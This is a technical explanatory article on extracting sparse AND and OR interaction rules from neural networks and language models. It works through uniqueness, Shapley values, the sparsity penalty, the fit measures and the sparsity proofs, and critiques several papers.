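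### When the list of rules is unique

If an explanation uses only AND rules, exactly one list of effects matches all the scores. Jie Ren and colleagues prove this by working up from the smallest sets. Suppose two lists both match the scores. With everything masked, only the constant applies, so the two constants must be equal. With one word present, only that word's rule is added, so the single-word effects must be equal too. For any larger set of words S, once the two lists agree on all smaller sets, the score with only the words in S present determines the effect of S, so the lists must agree on that effect as well.

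Li and Zhang state the same result for explanations that use only OR rules, and it follows from the AND case by swapping "present" and "masked". Because the effects are unique, two researchers who make the same choices get the same effects, with no randomness from sampling or fitting. Uniqueness also means that if the score consists of one AND rule, such as 3 points when three particular words are all present, the AND formula gives that rule an effect of 3 and every other set an effect of zero.

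The effects are unique only when all the rules are of one type. With ten variables, allowing both AND and OR rules gives 1,023 possible rules of each type, plus a constant. That makes 2,047 unknowns for 1,024 equations, so infinitely many lists of effects match the model's outputs.

The effects are also linear, so if a score is the sum of two parts, each rule's effect for the whole score is the sum of its effects for the parts. A researcher can therefore divide a score between AND and OR rules by applying the AND formula to one part and the OR formula to the other, and the total still matches the score. Cheng and colleagues assign the constant to the AND part so that it isn't counted twice.

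### From rules to Shapley values

The Shapley value measures each word's importance with one number. When the words are unmasked one at a time, each word is credited with the change in the score when it appears. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of unmasking.

An AND rule adds its effect when the last of its words appears. In a random order, each of its m words is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/m of the effect on average. Adding up a word's shares from all the rules that contain it gives

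$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I^{\text{and}}_{S}}{|S|}$$

Jie Ren and colleagues derive this formula through a longer calculation. In the "take it easy" example, "take" gets 0.5 from its own rule, 0.25 from the pair and 1 from the three-word rule, for a total of 1.75. "It" gets 1, although unmasking that word alone does not change the score, and "easy" gets 2.25. The three values add up to 5, the difference between the intact score of 6 and the constant of 1.

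Other methods divide the same effects differently. Deng and colleagues show this for fourteen methods, and illustrate it with a toy model that recognises a study room. A book adds 3 to the score, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2. The Shapley value divides the joint effect of 2 equally among the three objects, while Occlusion-1 gives each object the whole drop in the score that masking it causes.

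| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Occlusion-1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The score is only 5, so Occlusion-1 counts the joint effect three times. Deng and colleagues argue that a method should give each joint effect only to the variables involved, and that the shares should add up to the whole effect. The Shapley value meets both conditions.

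Other versions share effects among groups. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs leaves single-word effects unchanged and divides each larger effect equally among the pairs inside it. In the study room, the book keeps its 3 points, and each of the three pairs receives two thirds of a point.

An OR rule also divides its effect equally, because it adds the effect when the first of its words appears, and each word is equally likely to be first. Shapley values are therefore the same whichever rule type a researcher uses. In the film review with scores of 0 and −2, the AND rules give each word −2 plus half of +2, which is −1, and the single OR rule gives each word half of −2, which is also −1. However, very different networks can have the same Shapley values. Each word would also get −1 if the review lost 2 points only when both words were present, or if each word subtracted 1 point regardless of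 the other.

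## Finding a short mixture of AND and OR rules

When an explanation can contain both AND and OR rules, infinitely many lists of effects match the network's scores exactly. Li and Zhang look for the list whose effects have the smallest sum of absolute values. Later papers by Quanshi Zhang's group and by Qin and colleagues use nearly the same procedure.

### Splitting each score

The procedure starts from the network's scores on all the masked states and divides each score into an AND part and an OR part:

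$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v(T) - \gamma_T$$

Each masked state T has its own adjustable number γ_T, so ten input variables give 1,024 of them. The AND and OR formulas then turn the two parts into effects. Since the parts always add up to v(T), the rules match the network exactly throughout the search. A computer then adjusts the γ values to minimise a penalty, the sum of the absolute effects:

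$$\min_{\{\gamma_T\}} \; \sum_{S} \left|I^{\text{and}}_{S}\right| + \left|I^{\text{or}}_{S}\right|$$

The film review from the previous section scores 0 when "boring" and "disappointing" are both masked and −2 otherwise. Li and Zhang start with every γ at zero, so AND rules explain half of each score and OR rules explain the other half.

| Rule | Effect at the start | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
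| AND {boring} | −1 | 0 |
| AND {disappointing} | −1 | 0 |
| AND {boring, disappointing} | +1 | 0 |
| OR {boring, disappointing} | −1 | −2 |
| Penalty | 4 | 2 |

The search raises γ from 0 to 1 in the three states with a word present. This moves the whole score into the OR part and leaves a single rule.

The halves in the formula are only a starting point, because the search can move any amount from one part to the other. It can also reach every exact mixture of rules. If we set the AND part of each state to the sum of the mixture's AND effects that the state triggers, the formulas return that mixture's effects. Adjusting the split is therefore equivalent to choosing the effects directly, as Li and Zhang, and also Lou and colleagues, point out.

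Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, give a larger example, a function of five inputs that are each 0 or 1:

$$f = x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + (x_4 \text{ OR } x_5)$$

Three AND rules and one OR rule, each with an effect of 1, explain the output with a penalty of 4. Six AND rules also explain it, because x₄ OR x₅ equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅, but their penalty is 6, so minimising the penalty gives the four-rule version.

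*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* gives the full procedure in pseudocode. The program computes the effects and their penalty, adjusts the γ values, and repeats until the penalty almost stops changing. It then keeps only the effects above a threshold. Extracting the rules for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average.

### Why the penalty uses absolute values

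A more direct goal would be to minimise the number of rules. Ren and colleagues state a similar goal for AND rules, which limits how many rules the explanation may contain, but they consider it too difficult to optimise directly. They replace the number of rules with the sum of absolute effects, as in the lasso, a widely used statistical method.

This sum favours short lists because shrinking a small effect lowers the penalty as much as shrinking a large one by the same amount. Reducing an effect from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.1, and so does reducing one from 2.1 to 2. The search therefore tends to push weak effects all the way to zero. If the penalty used squared effects, the first change would lower it by only 0.01 and the second by 0.41, so weak effects would tend to stay nonzero.

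In the film review, minimising the sum of squares gives six non-zero effects instead of one. The OR rule for the pair gets −4/3, the AND rule for the pair gets +2/3, and each word gets −1/3 as an AND rule and −1/3 as an OR rule. These effects still reproduce all four scores, but the explanation is much harder to read.

The penalty can't make every explanation short. With ten input variables there are 2,046 possible rules. By a standard result for linear programs, at least one best list has at most 1,023 non-zero effects. Fitting random scores would almost always take all 1,023, so the penalty alone only halves the number of rules. Lou and colleagues usually find 50 to 150 rules per input, so the rest of the reduction must come from the network's scores or from the approximations described below.

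Ren and colleagues had earlier rejected optimising the effects directly, arguing that effects set by an optimiser lack support for their "physical meanings", whereas the Harsanyi dividend has a meaning in game theory. Instead, they removed weak AND rules one at a time, each time choosing the rule whose removal harmed the match least, and left the other effects unchanged. The AND effects in a mixture are still Harsanyi dividends, but of an AND part chosen by the optimiser, so the same objection seems to apply to the later method.

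### Allowing a small error

Li and Zhang shorten the list further by letting the rules match each score only approximately. They replace v(T) with v(T) − δ_T, where δ_T is another adjustable number kept within a small tolerance, and choose δ and γ together to minimise the same penalty.

One reason for this step is that small irregularities in the scores can produce large effects for long rules. If an explanation uses only AND rules, the effect of an m-word rule is calculated by adding and subtracting 2^m scores. If each score is off by up to 0.01, a two-word effect can be off by 0.04 and a ten-word effect by more than 10. The worst case is unlikely, but even independent random errors typically grow 32-fold in a ten-word rule. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this sensitivity as the reason for removing noise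 from the scores.

The tolerance varies between papers. All of them base it on the change in score between the fully masked input and the intact one, but some calculate this change for each input and others average it over many inputs.

| Paper | Tolerance | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang (2023) | 5% | this input's change |
| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | 2% | the mean change over inputs |
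| *Reconciling Contradictory Views* (May 2026) | 1% | this input's change |
| Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) | 2% | the mean change over inputs |

For an input with an average change in score, the 2% tolerance is less than half the original 5% tolerance, but it can be larger than the original for inputs with much smaller changes. If the mean change is 10, the 2% tolerance is 0.2 for every input. For an input whose own change is only 1, that is 20% of the change, compared with 5% under the original rule. Basing the tolerance on each input's own change avoids this, but the tolerance is then almost zero when the fully masked and intact scores happen to be close, even if the scores in between vary widely.

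The tolerance also shrinks the effects, because the search uses any permitted error that lowers the penalty. In the film review, a tolerance of 5% of the change in score permits an error of 0.1. The search can raise the three scores of −2 to −1.9, which shrinks the OR effect from −2 to −1.9. If it can also lower the constant to −0.1, the effect becomes −1.8, a tenth smaller than in an exact match. Some of the sparsity in a published explanation may therefore come from the tolerance.

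### Dropping weak rules

Most of the remaining effects are small but not zero, so the last step keeps only the salient interactions, those whose absolute effects exceed a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use the tolerance as the threshold. Cheng and colleagues also set theirs at 2% of the mean change in score.

Rules that are weak individually may still matter together. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* reports average rule strengths for an assault case with ten input phrases. For the legal model SaulLM-7B, the 50 strongest rules had an average absolute effect of 0.078, and the roughly 2,000 others averaged 0.005. The absolute effects therefore total about 4 for the strong rules and about 10 for the weak ones. For a second legal model, BAI-Law-13B, the totals are about 2.4 and 8. Weak positive and negative effects can offset each other, so dropping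 the weak rules may change the scores very little. A researcher has to check this by comparing the shortened list with the network.

The threshold can also remove a single word whose total effect is large enough to keep. For one word, the AND rule and the OR rule are the same function, so an effect of 0.08 can be split into an AND effect of 0.04 and an OR effect of 0.04 without changing the penalty. A threshold of 0.05 would then drop both. Adding the two effects before applying the threshold prevents this.

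### What the penalty leaves undecided

With ten input variables, a mixture has 2,047 weights to fit 1,024 scores. Counting each single-word rule only once removes just ten of those weights. The penalty narrows the choice of mixture considerably but often leaves ties.

The simplest tie comes from rearranging the identity in Chen and colleagues' example:

$$a + b = (a \text{ OR } b) + (a \text{ AND } b)$$

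Suppose that two words each add 1 to the score, independently of each other. One explanation has two single-word rules, each with an effect of 1. Another has an OR rule and an AND rule for the pair, also with effects of 1. Both explanations have two rules and a penalty of 2, but the second includes two interactions between the words, while the first includes none.

The same exchange affects the film review from the first section, which scored 0.4 with both words masked, −1.6 with only one word present and −2.1 with both present.

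| "boring" | "disappointing" | OR of the pair | AND of the pair | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0 | +1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.75 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The penalty rules out the first list, which uses only AND rules, but is the same for the other three. These contain two, four and three rules, so a list with the smallest penalty isn't necessarily the shortest, although many of the papers say that the procedure extracts the "sparsest" interactions. The lists can also be interpreted differently. In the second, a reviewer who uses both words is especially unhappy, while in the last, each word has a small effect of its own and the combination adds nothing.

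For any number of words, a best list that includes two positive single-word effects, or two negative ones, is tied with others. Moving a small amount t from each of the two words to the pair's OR and AND rules lowers the penalty on the single words by 2t and raises the penalty on the pair by at most 2t. The total penalty can't fall, because the list was already one of the best, so it stays the same.

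Chen and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They ran the search twice, with different initial γ values, on BERT, an older language model, using a sentence from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. They kept the 100 strongest rules of each type from each run, and only 21% of the rules overlapped. This is a poor result, because two random selections of 100 rules would overlap by about 10% if the sentence had ten input variables.

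They attribute the difference to local minima, meaning that each search got stuck in a different place with a similar penalty. This can't be quite right, because the penalty is a convex function of the γ values, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Either both searches reached the same lowest penalty or at least one stopped too early. The cutoff may also have exaggerated the difference. If fewer than 100 rules of each type were strong, the rest of each list came from near-zero effects whose ranking is close to arbitrary. It would be useful to know how well the ten or twenty strongest rules agreed.

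Starting every search at γ = 0, as Li and Zhang do, makes the result reproducible, but it doesn't show that the selected list is better than the others tied with it. When a study compares rules between two models, or before and after training, some of the differences could therefore come from the search. An exact linear-programming solver can address this by finding the lowest penalty and then the smallest and largest value that each effect takes among the tied lists. An effect that stays near −2 in all of them would be much more convincing than one that ranges from −0.5 to 0.

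Chen and colleagues instead fit several networks together and favour rules that the networks share. They appear to have run the only restart test of this kind, and the later papers on language models reuse the penalty without comparing it with alternatives. An explanation that uses only AND rules avoids the problem because its effects are unique. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) uses only AND rules when counting salient rules, but it still removes small errors from the scores first.

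### Grouping shared words in an And-Or graph

A list of 50 rules may repeat the same words many times. Ren and colleagues make lists of AND rules more compact by arranging them in an And-Or graph. The bottom layer has a node for each input variable, the next layer has an AND node for each rule, and the top node adds up the effects of the triggered rules. When several rules share a group of words, that group can have its own node. For example, if {take, it} has a node, the rule {take, it, easy} needs only two connections, one to that node and one to "easy".

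The method chooses these groups by minimum description length, a principle that favours the summary that takes the least information to write down. The description length has two parts:

$$L = -\kappa \sum_{m} p(m) \log p(m) \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{S} \sum_{m \in S} \log p(m)$$

Here m is a word or a group. Its share p(m) is proportional to the total strength of the rules that use it directly. The first part measures the length of the description needed for the nodes, and the second is the average length needed to write a rule with them, with stronger rules counting for more. The weight κ is 10 divided by the total strength of all the rules.

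Suppose the only rules are {take, it, easy} and {sit, take, it}, each with an effect of 2. "Take" and "it" then each have a share of 1/3, and "easy" and "sit" each have 1/6. The nodes require 4.8 bits and the average rule requires 5.8, about 10.6 in total. If the method adds a node for {take, it}, that group has a share of 1/2 and the other two words have 1/4 each. The nodes then require 3.75 bits and the average rule requires 3. This lowers the total to 6.75, so the method adds the group. It continues greedily, adding one group at a time.

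Ren and colleagues used these graphs to examine mistakes by a network that judges whether sentences are grammatical. In one case, the correct phrase "she was" counted against the sentence. In another, "John placed" lowered the score directly, regardless of the more complex structure around it. They also found that, among graphs explaining the same proportion of the effects, those for networks trained to resist deliberately altered inputs had fewer nodes and connections.

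Adding groups changes how the rules are written down but not the effects or the predicted scores. A node for {take, it} therefore shows only that several rules contain both words, not that the network processes them as a unit. The choice of groups can also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every effect halves κ, which reduces the penalty for nodes relative to rules, even though the rules' relative strengths don't change.

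## How closely the rules reproduce the network

A full list of rule effects reproduces the network's scores on masked inputs, apart from any small error that the researcher allows. But a list of 2,046 rules is too long to read, so researchers keep only the strongest ones. The exact matching theorem doesn't cover a shortened list, so they have to measure how closely it reproduces the network's scores.

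### One hundred rules for a thousand scores

The main measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues in August 2026. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category, and PointNet, which classifies 3D point clouds, on 100 motorbikes. They also tested language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including Phi-4 and members of the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on 100 sentences about subjects such as trade, public health and climate.

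The explanation of each input keeps the 100 rules with the largest absolute effects and leaves those effects unchanged. One hundred is more than the average number of salient interactions in any of the models. Dropping the other rules can shift all the predicted scores up or down, so the explanation also includes a bias term, a constant that makes the average error over the masked states zero. It therefore uses 101 numbers to reproduce 1,024 scores for a ten-variable input, or 512 scores for a motorbike, which has only nine parts.

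The fit had an R² of 0.997 ± 0.002 across the models. R² compares the explanation's squared errors with those of a very crude alternative, which predicts the same average score for every masked state of an input:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{x'} \left(v(x') - \hat h(x')\right)^2}{\sum_{x}\sum_{x'} \left(v(x') - \bar v(x)\right)^2}$$

Here x′ runs over the masked states of each input x, ĥ is the shortened model with its bias term, and v̄(x) is the average score over the masked states of x. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for an explanation that predicts the scores no better than their average does.

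For example, the two strongest rules for the invented "take it easy" scores in the section on computing effects are {take, it, easy}, with an effect of 3, and {easy}, with an effect of 1. If we keep only these two rules, the bias term is 1.375.

| Words present | Network's score | Two rules plus bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.375 | −0.375 |
| take | 1.5 | 1.375 | 0.125 |
| it | 1 | 1.375 | −0.375 |
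| easy | 2 | 2.375 | −0.375 |
| take, it | 1.5 | 1.375 | 0.125 |
| take, easy | 3 | 2.375 | 0.625 |
| it, easy | 2 | 2.375 | −0.375 |
| take, it, easy | 6 | 5.375 | 0.625 |

The squared errors add up to about 1.4. The squared distances of the eight scores from their average add up to 19, so R² is 1 − 1.4/19, or about 0.93.

### What an R² of 0.997 means

An R² of 0.997 is a very good fit for most purposes. It leaves 0.3% of the variance in the scores unexplained, so the typical error is about 5.5% of their standard deviation (the square root of 0.003). If an input's log odds have a standard deviation of 2 across its masked states, the typical error is 0.11, which changes the odds by about 12%.

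The R² of 0.997 is also much higher than 100 rules could achieve on arbitrary scores. Suppose the 1,024 scores were independent random numbers, and a researcher wrote them as a sum of standard orthogonal patterns, as a sound can be written as a sum of pure tones. Keeping 100 patterns chosen in advance would give an R² of about 0.10, and keeping the 100 largest after seeing the scores would give about 0.43. AND and OR rules aren't orthogonal, so this is only a rough guide, but the gap is so large that the network's scores must have a good deal of structure.

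However, R² gives every masked state equal weight. A ten-word input has 1,024 states, and 89% of them keep three to seven words. Only one is the intact input, which is usually what people want to explain. An explanation could miss the intact score by 1.7 standard deviations and still have an R² of 0.997 if it were nearly perfect everywhere else. In the table above, the intact sentence has one of the two largest errors. It would be useful to report the error on intact inputs separately.

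The formula also sums the errors over all inputs before dividing, so inputs whose scores vary a lot dominate the result. Suppose one input has a variance of 9.9 and a perfect fit, while another has a variance of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.03. Their combined R² is 0.997, although the second input's own R² is only 0.7. The formula is usefully strict in measuring variation around each input's own average, so an explanation does not raise its R² by predicting that one sentence generally scores higher than another.

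### Matching curves for language models

Two other papers from 2026 use plots to check the fit on language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, from May, covers four combinations of model and data: Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit comments labelled by emotion, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on legal questions, and Gemma-3-4B-it on general instructions. For each combination, the paper plots the language model's scores on the masked states from highest to lowest, with the logical model's scores in the same order. The two curves nearly coincide.

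The plots combine the masked states of several inputs, so a good match may be less impressive than it looks. If one input's scores run from −12 to −8 and another's from 0 to 4, an explanation that matched only each input's average score would still follow much of the combined curve.

The same paper shows histograms of the errors, with each error divided by the difference between the intact and fully masked scores for that input. The errors cluster tightly around zero. But the extraction procedure limits the error to 1% of that difference, so if the plotted models kept all their rules, the histogram would be narrow for any network. The paper doesn't give an R² or the number of rules in the plotted models, so it's hard to tell how much the histograms show about short lists of rules.

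Lou and colleagues published similar curves in June and concluded that the rules provide "a compact functional approximation to the LLM prediction". *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* includes a similar plot for legal cases. These plots agree with the August result, but of the four papers, only the August one reports a numerical measure of the fit.

### Why these are not tests of prediction

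Zhang and colleagues derive the rules from 1,024 scores and evaluate them on the same scores, so the remaining error is a training error. The method uses every masked state, which leaves none for testing the fitted model. The R² therefore measures how well a short list of rules summarises existing scores. It doesn't show that the rules can predict new ones. The matching curves have the same limitation.

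In a held-out test, a researcher could run the network on 800 of the 1,024 masked states, fit a short list of rules to those scores, and predict the scores for the other 224. The usual AND and OR formulas need all the scores, so the researcher would have to fit the effects by regression instead. This kind of test suits long inputs, which have too many masked states to run them all.

A more demanding test would change the text. A researcher could extract rules for ten words in a prompt, rewrite a sentence elsewhere in the prompt, and run the network again on all 1,024 masked states. The old rules predict a score for each state, so the researcher could calculate their R² against the new scores. Replacing one of the ten words would be harder to test, because the rules only cover whether each original word is present or masked. For example, rules extracted from a film review containing "boring"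 don't cover what happens when "dull" replaces it.

None of the fits described above comes from a test of this kind. A few examples of how individual effects change with the wording suggest that the results of such a test could be poor. In the multiple-choice question from Qin and colleagues, capitalising one word of the template almost eliminated the effect of {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs}.

Ren and colleagues compare two orderings of the same words in a sentiment classifier. The AND effect of {just, not, very, smart} is −0.7 in "it's just not very smart" and +3.6 in "it's not just very smart". The network is right to treat the sentences differently because their meanings differ, but using the first sentence's rules to predict the second would get the direction wrong.

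They also report that "He is just not very smart" and "it's just not very smart" have the same effects, to three decimal places, for every rule within {not, very, smart}. They conclude that such rules can act as shared building blocks across sentences. But the sentences differ only in their first two tokens, and the calculation of AND effects masks both tokens in every state it uses. Given the same baseline values, the network receives identical inputs for both sentences, so the effects have to be equal.

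### Recovering known rules

The 2023 version of Ren and colleagues' paper includes an older kind of test, in which the researchers know the right rules in advance. They generated 100 functions such as

$$y = x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$$

where each x is 0 or 1. Each product is an AND rule with an effect of 1. The functions had ten inputs and 10 to 100 terms. If m true rules applied to an input, the researchers took the m strongest rules from the explanation and measured the overlap, which is the number of rules on both lists divided by the number on either.

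They repeated the test on 100 functions that also contain a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). They then trained two kinds of small network on ten functions built from AND and OR conditions. For comparison, they used two older measures of interaction from game theory, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index.

| What they explained | AND rules | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | Shapley–Taylor, up to triples |
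|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions with a sigmoid | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Five-layer network with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The perfect result for sums of products shows only that the code works, because each of these functions has only one possible list of AND effects. The sigmoid functions are a slightly harder test because they aren't exactly short sums of rules.

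The older indices do worse largely because they redistribute the AND effects among other sets. When the Shapley–Taylor index is limited to pairs, it divides the effect of {x₃, x₄, x₅} among the pairs inside that set, so the full set can never appear in its results. For the function above, its top three sets would be {x₁, x₃}, {x₄, x₆} and one of those pairs, which gives an overlap of 2/4. The Shapley interaction index is not limited to pairs, but it gives each set a share of the effect of every larger rule that contains it. A variable that appears in ten pair rules, each with an effect of 1, gets an index of 5 even if it has no effect alone.

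The trained networks provide better evidence, since a network could fit the data without learning the intended rules. Ren and colleagues give this possibility as the reason the overlap is slightly below 1. The inputs were eight random numbers, and they counted a rule as present when all its variables exceeded 0.5. In their example function, the true rules are {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃, x₄} and {x₃, x₅}. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, about 80% of them contain none of these rules and 17% contain exactly one. For a function like this, the test mostly measures whether the strongest rule is the right one. Finding the right rule among 255 possible ones is still a good result.

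These tests show that the AND formula can find rules when the function is made of a few of them. Researchers can't run the same test on a large language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows its true rules.

### The 2023 comparison with other explanations

Ren and colleagues also compared how well different explanations reproduce a network's scores on masked inputs. Their measure, which they call unfaithfulness, is the average squared difference between the network's score and the sum of the effects for the variables present:

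$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{T \subseteq N}\left[\, v(T) - \sum_{S \subseteq T} w_S \right]^2$$

For methods that give each word a single value, they add up the values of the words present. These are the results for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews:

| Explanation | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|
| AND rules | 0.0000000000014 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to triples | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 4.05 |
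| Shapley value | 15.8 |
| Occlusion | 65.9 |
| Shapley interaction index | 166 |
| LRP | 258 |
| Input × Gradient | about 1,000 |

The AND rules were certain to have the lowest error, because the measure is the error in the equation that defines exact matching, and AND effects satisfy that equation for any network. The tiny error that remains is rounding error. The result also depends on keeping all 2^n effects, so it doesn't describe the short lists that people read.

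The other methods' values aren't meant to be added up to predict the score of a half-masked sentence. Shapley values and occlusion measure each word's contribution to the score of the intact sentence. Input × Gradient uses the slope of the score at the intact input, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the layers to the input.

The "take it easy" example shows how much such a comparison depends on its details. The table gives the R² for predicting all eight scores, using either the fully masked score as the constant or the adjustable bias term from the August 2026 paper.

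| Explanation | Fully masked score as constant | Adjustable bias |
|---|---|---|
| Two strongest AND rules | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Shapley values | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Best-fitting weight for each word | not applicable | 0.72 |

Shapley values look almost useless when the bias is fixed at the fully masked score, but they do nearly as well as the best possible set of word weights when the bias is adjustable. In the 2023 comparison, the other methods had no adjustable bias. The two AND rules still do best, because the example has a strong three-word effect that no set of word weights can represent.

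For shortened lists, Ren and colleagues used another measure:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{K}{K + |\Delta|}$$

Here K is the sum of the kept rules' absolute effects, and Δ is the part of the intact score they leave unexplained. This ratio uses only the intact input. If a researcher drops two rules with effects of +5 and −5, the effects cancel in the intact score and the ratio doesn't change, although the explanation may be wrong by 5 in many masked states. The R² from 2026 is a better measure because it includes those errors.

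A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of adjustable weights and fit them all to the same masked states. The 0.997 would be much more impressive if a model with one weight per word reached only 0.6 than if it reached 0.98.

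## Why a few rules often suffice, and when they do not

With ten input variables, an explanation can contain 2,046 AND and OR rules. Explaining random scores would take about half of them, but researchers typically count fewer than 150 salient interactions in a trained network. Quanshi Zhang's group has published two mathematical explanations of why so few are needed. Both start from how the average score rises as a researcher unmasks more of the input.

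### How many rules researchers find

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted the salient interactions for each input and found that the average per model ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. An interaction counted as salient if its absolute effect exceeded 2% of the mean change in score between the fully masked and intact inputs. The counts didn't change much with model size, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that sparsity is not a by-product of a small or a large network.

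In June 2026, Lou and colleagues reported 50 to 150 rules per prompt. Their procedure also uses a salience threshold, but they don't give its value. A lower threshold would produce a higher count from the same effects, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues found at most about 5,000 rules across 100 inputs, or 50 per input.

Lou and colleagues also plotted the effects for 20 prompts in each combination of model and dataset, from strongest to weakest. The curves drop steeply and then stay close to zero. However, they divided all the effects by the largest one in the combination, so one prompt with an unusually strong rule could make the others look sparser than they are. If that rule had an effect of 10 and another prompt's strongest rule had an effect of 0.5, all of the second prompt's effects would appear at or below 5% on the plot.

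### Three conditions on the average score

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, gave the first proof, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2024. It covers explanations that use only AND rules. Let ū(m) be the average score over all masked states with exactly m variables present, minus the score with everything masked. With ten variables, ū(5) is an average over 252 states, while ū(10) comes from the intact input alone. The proof assumes three conditions:

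1. No AND rule with more than M variables has any effect, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. The average doesn't fall too steeply under masking. For some positive constant p, and whenever m′ is smaller than m,

$$\bar u(m') \ge \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p} \bar u(m)$$

The case for the first condition is that very long rules are fragile. A rule that requires 100 words would stop applying if any one of them were missing, so it would probably be a quirk of the training data. The second condition allows individual words to lower the score, as long as the score rises on average as more words are included.

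The third condition is restrictive only when p is small. If p is 1, masking half the input leaves at least half of the average score. If p is 1.5, it leaves at least 35%, and if p is 10, it may leave only 0.1%. The theorem sets no upper limit on p, and any rising curve that is above zero with one variable present satisfies the condition for some p.

### From averages to order sums

The next step connects the averages to the rules. Suppose that m of the n variables are present, chosen at random. A rule over k variables applies only if all k are among them. The probability of this, q(m, k), is the same for every rule of that order, so the average score depends only on the sum of the effects of each order, A^(k):

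$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} q(m,k)\, A^{(k)}, \qquad q(m,k) = \frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}$$

In the "take it easy" example, the single-word effects add up to 1.5, the two-word effects add up to 0.5, and the three-word rule has an effect of 3. If two of the three words are present, each single-word rule applies with probability 2/3 and each two-word rule with probability 1/3, so their total effect averages 1 + 0.17 = 1.17. This matches the three two-word scores of 1.5, 3 and 2, which average 2.17, or 1.17 more than the constant of 1.

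The equations can also be solved in the other direction:

$$A^{(k)} = \binom{n}{k} \sum_{j=0}^{k} (-1)^{k-j} \binom{k}{j}\, \bar u(j)$$

This is the AND formula applied to the averages. For the three-word rule, it gives 5 − 3 × 1.17 + 3 × 0.5 ≈ 3. So the ten averages for a ten-word input determine the ten order sums, but not how each sum is divided among the individual rules.

The second condition means that none of the averages is negative, and setting m′ to 1 in the third shows that ū(m) is at most m^p times ū(1). From these bounds, Ren and colleagues derive that each order sum grows roughly like n^(p+δ) times ū(1). They write each order sum as a number in base n and show that its leading part can't be very large without pushing some average outside the bounds, unless the sums for different orders offset one another. The extra exponent δ allows for this offsetting.

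### From order sums to a number of rules

An order sum can be small even when there are many rules. Ten words, for example, form 45 pairs. If 23 of the pairs have an effect of +1 and 22 have an effect of −1, the order sum is only 1, although all 45 rules are strong. A single pair rule of +1 would give the same average scores.

The second step therefore needs a measure of cancellation. Ren and colleagues define η^(k) as the order sum divided by the total strength of the rules of that order, meaning the sum of their absolute effects. In the example, it is 1/45. If all the effects have the same sign, its size is 1. The number of rules of order k with absolute effects of at least τ then satisfies

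$$R^{(k)} \le \frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\, |\eta^{(k)}|}$$

By the definition of η, the order sum divided by η is the total strength. The inequality therefore limits how many rules can be salient. For example, if the total strength is 10, at most 100 rules can have effects of at least 0.1 each. If η isn't tiny and the order sum grows slowly with n, the number of salient rules must be much smaller than the number of possible ones.

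This makes the role of η a little circular. A researcher has to calculate every effect to measure η, and could then count the strong rules directly. The theorem would predict sparsity in advance only if there were a separate reason to expect limited cancellation, which Ren and colleagues assume but do not prove.

### The early test

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on three older language models, using 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They chose ten meaningful words from each sentence as input variables and had the models predict the next meaningful word. They counted a rule as salient if its absolute effect exceeded 5% of the largest absolute effect.

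| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs whose average score rises throughout | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient AND rules for those inputs | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient AND rules for the other inputs | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The bounds are about six times the actual counts, but they are still informative because there are 1,023 possible AND rules. A small network trained on tabular data had 54 rules, compared with a bound of 229, using a threshold of 10% instead of 5%. The measured values of p for the language models were around 0.9 to 1.5.

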